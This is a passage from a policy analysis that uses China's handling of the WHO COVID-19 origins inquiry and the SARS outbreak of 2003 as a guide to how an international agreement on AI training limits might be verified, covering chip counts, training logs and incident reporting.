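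WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, SAGO's second report, was published on 27 June 2025 and concluded that the available evidence favored an animal source. But WHO said that China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that a laboratory accident could therefore be "neither confirmed nor excluded", according to Saudi Gazette. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members stood by the findings in an article that the University of Nebraska Medical Center republished as *COVID's origins*.

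Governments other than China also withheld information. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported Tedros as saying that WHO had asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origin but had not seen them. The United States, which had pressed hardest for access to Wuhan, left WHO in January 2026.

Beijing had already published its own account, the State Council Information Office's white paper *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025). It appeared on 30 April 2025, less than two weeks after the White House launched a web page blaming a laboratory leak. China's National Health Commission (2025) presented the white paper as a record of openness. Reuters (2025) reported that the Chinese government wanted the next investigation to take place in the United States and accused Washington of pretending "to be deaf and dumb".

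| Request | Beijing's response |
|---|---|
| An international body to organize the study | Accepted, after negotiating the terms |
| Foreign experts in Wuhan | Accepted, in a team that was half Chinese |
| Visits to hospitals, markets and the virology institute | Accepted, by prior agreement |
| Original records of the 174 early patients | Disputed: summaries, and by China's account viewing without copies |
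| Audits of Wuhan laboratories | Refused |
| A second phase centered on China | Refused, with a proposal to look in other countries |
| Early genetic sequences and laboratory safety records | Not provided by June 2025 |

Beijing accepted people and places much more readily than records. For AI, this again favors counting chips over checking training logs.

### What was different about SARS

China's handling of an earlier coronavirus makes the refusal look less inevitable. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, and Chinese authorities did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The first WHO team reached Beijing that month but could not go to Guangdong. A second team reached Guangdong in early April.

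Officials in Beijing reported only a few dozen cases and left out patients in military hospitals. A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed the deception to journalists in April. WHO experts entered military hospitals a week later and said publicly that the capital might have as many as 200 cases. On 20 April the government raised its count from 37 to more than 300 and removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. It then reported cases daily and worked closely with WHO.

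A year later, in the spring of 2004, China even let WHO experts help investigate a laboratory leak. Researchers had caught SARS at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. Nine people fell ill and one died. The health ministry blamed failures at the laboratory, and the head of China's disease control center resigned. This is the closest precedent for an outside inquiry into a Chinese laboratory accident, and it contradicts the claim that Beijing would never allow one. But the Chinese government had announced the outbreak itself, and few people had been harmed.

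Several things had changed by 2021. In 2003 WHO had advised travelers to avoid Guangdong and then Beijing, and China had a reason to cooperate because WHO would lift the advice only once it trusted China's figures. In 2021 China had closed its own borders, and WHO had no similar advice to lift. The leaders of 2003 had just taken office and could blame the concealment on two officials, but Xi had publicly taken charge of the response to COVID-19. Relations with Washington were also much better in 2003, and SARS killed fewer than 800 people worldwide.

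The purpose of the visits mattered too. In February 2020, while the epidemic was still severe in Wuhan, China admitted a joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts to study the outbreak and advise on the response. Xi was already in power and relations with Washington were already poor, so neither can fully explain why the later requests failed. A search for the source of the disease was much less useful to Beijing than immediate help in stopping it, and might embarrass the government.

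### Inquiries into blame and standing verification

An inquiry into an accident concerns facts that the government can no longer change. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Chinese officials are 90 percent sure a laboratory's records would clear it. China would lose 100 points if the records proved fault and gain only 5 if they were clean, because many critics would not believe a clean result. Opening the records would then bring an expected loss of 10 points and an expected gain of 4.5, so Beijing would refuse. With these numbers, it would refuse whenever the chance of finding fault was above about 5 percent, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt.

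A worse disaster makes refusal more likely. If proof of fault carried a penalty of 200 points, Beijing would refuse whenever the chance of such proof was above about 2.5 percent. This seriously weakens the argument that a sufficiently frightening accident would open laboratories, at least in the country where it happened. Legal liability is one real penalty. In March 2025 an American federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic. Beijing ignored the case, but its lawyers would have noticed what foreign courts might do with proof of a leak.

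Standing verification differs from an inquiry after a crisis because a government that accepts a ceiling on AI training can decide to obey it, and so keep the chance of a bad finding low. If that chance is 1 percent, opening the records is the better choice on the same numbers, with an expected loss of 1 point and an expected gain of almost 5. The gain could also be much larger, because China would learn whether American developers were obeying, and the Wuhan inquiry offered nothing comparable. China kept admitting chemical inspectors while it was refusing the laboratory audits.

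Other features of the case suggest that AI development would be harder to verify. The Wuhan Institute of Virology was unusually international. It had built its highest-security laboratory with French help, worked with a group funded by the US government and published its research in foreign journals. Beijing still would not open the institute's records to WHO, and it has more reason to protect a company whose training methods are commercial secrets and may have military value. The Data Security Law, which was not yet in force when Zeng refused, now gives officials another ground for refusing.

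Chinese officials may also remember how WHO's demands grew. They agreed to a joint study without audits, and within months of the study's report WHO wanted audits. In the climate talks, by contrast, China had negotiated each increase in scrutiny before it applied. An AI agreement could follow the climate example by barring inspectors from extending their mandate without consent, but Washington would then need to get the essential checks into the original agreement.

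The origins inquiry is good evidence that neither a UN body's involvement nor a large shock is enough to gain access. It does not show how often Beijing would refuse a check it had promised to accept, because China had never agreed to laboratory audits. It also does not show how much of Beijing's resistance was due to the subject and how much to the timing, when an American president had spent a year blaming China for the virus.

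Verification would also become harder to separate from blame as soon as inspectors found something wrong. If a chip count revealed 5,000 undeclared chips, an inquiry into who had hidden them would follow. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is even closer to the Wuhan case, because it deals with accidents that have already happened. Chinese officials could see an American request for a Chinese developer's logs as a demand for evidence against China.

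Governments have a standing procedure for sharing information about outbreaks before disputes over blame begin. After SARS, they revised the International Health Regulations, and China accepted the revised rules. A government must report a potential international emergency to WHO within 24 hours of assessing it, and must give a first reply within 24 hours if WHO asks about reports from other sources. WHO asked China about the pneumonia in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 44 patients on 3 January. That reply was late and incomplete, and Chinese laboratories did not publish a genome until 11 January, days after some of them had sequenced it. But the reply came within days, while SAGO, WHO's advisory group on origins, was still waiting for early sequences five years later.

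The September agreement on AI incidents contains no such duty to reply, as far as either government has disclosed. Adding one would not require inspectors. The two governments could also agree on how long developers must keep their AI agents' logs, since the hospitals in Wuhan destroyed early samples under routine rules before anyone knew investigators would want them.
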